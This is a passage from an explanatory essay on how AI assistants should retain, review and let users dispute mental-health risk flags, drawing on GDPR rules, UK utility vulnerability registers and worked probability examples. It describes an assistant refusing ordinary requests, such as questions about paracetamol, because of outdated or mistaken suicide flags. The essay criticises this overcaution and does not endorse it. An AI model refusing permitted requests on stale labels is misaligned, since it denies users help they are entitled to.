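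Limiting risk information to one session would keep old flags from affecting later conversations, but it would also remove the protection that OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to provide. A user who described a suicide plan in April would look like any other user in June unless the company had made an exception. Jewell and colleagues allow for exceptions but don't say how long they should last, and they leave numerical thresholds to later research.

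The paper states that nobody has tested whether the framework improves outcomes. It also declares commercial ties to Yuna, the AI mental health product it uses to illustrate the framework. All six listed contributors work either for Yuna or for Fit Minded, a company that Yuna paid to act as its scientific team. The paper states that their employment and pay don't depend on the results, but its argument that mental health software needs more memory of its users supports the kind of product Yuna sells. The paper's recommendations that users should be able to correct memories, pause collection and request deletion of risk-related information are less obviously in the company's interest.

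### Accuracy, deletion and data protection law

European users already have some legal control over labels. The GDPR and the UK's similar version of it require organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A note that presents last year's panic attacks as current could therefore cause legal as well as medical problems.

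Storing the user's words makes accuracy easier to maintain. "User has panic attacks" becomes false when the attacks stop, but "On 3 March, the user wrote that they thought they'd had a couple of panic attacks last spring" remains true. Even so, the GDPR's storage limitation rule allows an organisation to keep data that identifies a person only for as long as its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so a company has to justify its own, and the calculation above shows the kind of reasoning that might support it.

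Data about physical or mental health has extra protection. An organisation generally can't use it unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest defined in law. Another exception allows its use to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Someone chatting with an assistant during a crisis may well be able to consent, so a company couldn't assume this exception covers every suicide flag.

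People can ask a company to show them their data, correct it and fill in anything missing. If a user disputes a label's accuracy, they can ask the company to restrict use of the label while it checks. That would help the user who was asking about their sister, because the assistant would stop relying on the label in the meantime. People can also ask the company to delete their data if it is no longer needed, or if they withdraw their consent to its use and no other legal basis applies. This right to deletion has exceptions.

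Users can exercise these rights only if they know that there may be a label, and OpenAI's help page on memory doesn't explain how to see a safety summary. A European user could formally request their data, but few people would think to do so just because ChatGPT had become unusually cautious when discussing paracetamol.

### How British utilities review their registers

British energy and water companies keep priority services registers, which list customers who may need extra help. *Priority Services Register standards*, from Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, covers many groups, including people with a mental health condition, people going through a disruption such as bereavement, and people who need help only briefly or from time to time. Ofwat estimates that up to about half of all households may be eligible.

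Since April 2025, the standards have required water companies to try to contact at least 90% of registered households every two years and to reach at least 35%. The Welsh water company Dŵr Cymru has adopted the same targets and uses the contact to confirm that customers still need help. A company can meet the standard while failing to reach nearly two-thirds of its registered households in a two-year period, so an outdated entry could last a long time.

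An out-of-date entry is less worrying than an out-of-date suicide flag. The household may get bottled water it doesn't need when the supply fails, or a visitor may wait longer at the door. But if a company removes an entry too soon, a disabled person could be without water. Keeping an entry too long does much less harm than that, so it makes sense to keep entries for a long time. The same reasoning wouldn't justify a two-year review for an assistant that used a label to refuse requests.

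The registers also record what customers need, such as large print or extra time to reach the door. An assistant could often do the same. The note "prefers short steps when anxious" helps it explain a tax form, and is less likely than "has an anxiety disorder" to lead it to attribute chest pain to anxiety. But a company still needs health information in some cases, and replacing every diagnosis with a preference would hide information that matters for safety.

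Ofwat expects companies to tell customers when they have joined the register, what support they will receive and how to report a change. Energy UK's *PSR Consultation Response* (2024) recommends that customers should be able to enter their own needs, and that someone they nominate should be able to do this if they can't. Energy UK accepts that vulnerability can be permanent or temporary.

According to The Independent's *Ofwat launches new standards to improve services for vulnerable customers*, energy and water firms are to share details about vulnerable customers so that people don't have to explain their circumstances repeatedly. A mistake can then spread to several companies, so a correction has to reach all of them. Energy UK reports that some suppliers have begun to rely on substantial public interest instead of consent when they share the data. This may help companies support people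 who don't answer letters, but it gives customers less say over who knows about their condition.

### Users who delete a useful warning

The strongest reason to limit users' control is that someone in a suicidal crisis might delete the warning that would have led an assistant to help them. They may feel ashamed, want to avoid being stopped, or want to forget what they wrote. OpenAI guards against this by keeping its use of earlier conversations for safety separate from the memory settings, which means a user flagged by mistake can't opt out either.

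Another invented example shows how much weight the objection deserves. Suppose that of 100 newly flagged users, 60 are at risk and 40 are not. If 30% of those at risk and 60% of the others delete the flag, 18 people at risk and 24 who aren't will delete it, so 43% of the deleted flags will have been correct.

At a probability of 43%, a flag that only prompts a kind question is still well worth keeping if its benefit is 5 or 20 times its harm. A flag that leads to refusals is not worth keeping if its benefit and harm are equal, because the probability would have to be above 50%. The objection therefore supports asking some users how they are after they try to delete a flag, but not continuing to refuse their harmless requests.

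The calculation leaves out how people respond to a flag they can't remove. Some may stop telling the assistant about suicidal thoughts, which would leave no warning to keep. A reasonable compromise would let users see a safety summary, read the words that led to it and dispute it. Once a user disputed the summary, the assistant would immediately stop using it to refuse ordinary requests. If the company had a legal basis, it could still have the assistant check on the user for a short, published period, and end this sooner if the original message turned out to be about someone else.

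The veterans' directive allowed something similar even for patients flagged as violent, who might have had a strong reason to want the flag removed. They could ask a privacy officer to amend it, but they couldn't delete it themselves.

Deleting a flag also doesn't stop an assistant from recognising danger in what the user writes next. If someone removes every note and then describes a plan to end their life, the assistant should respond as urgently as it would have with the notes in place. The deletion matters most for people whose new messages look ordinary, such as the user who asks in June about a sleeping tablet after drinking.
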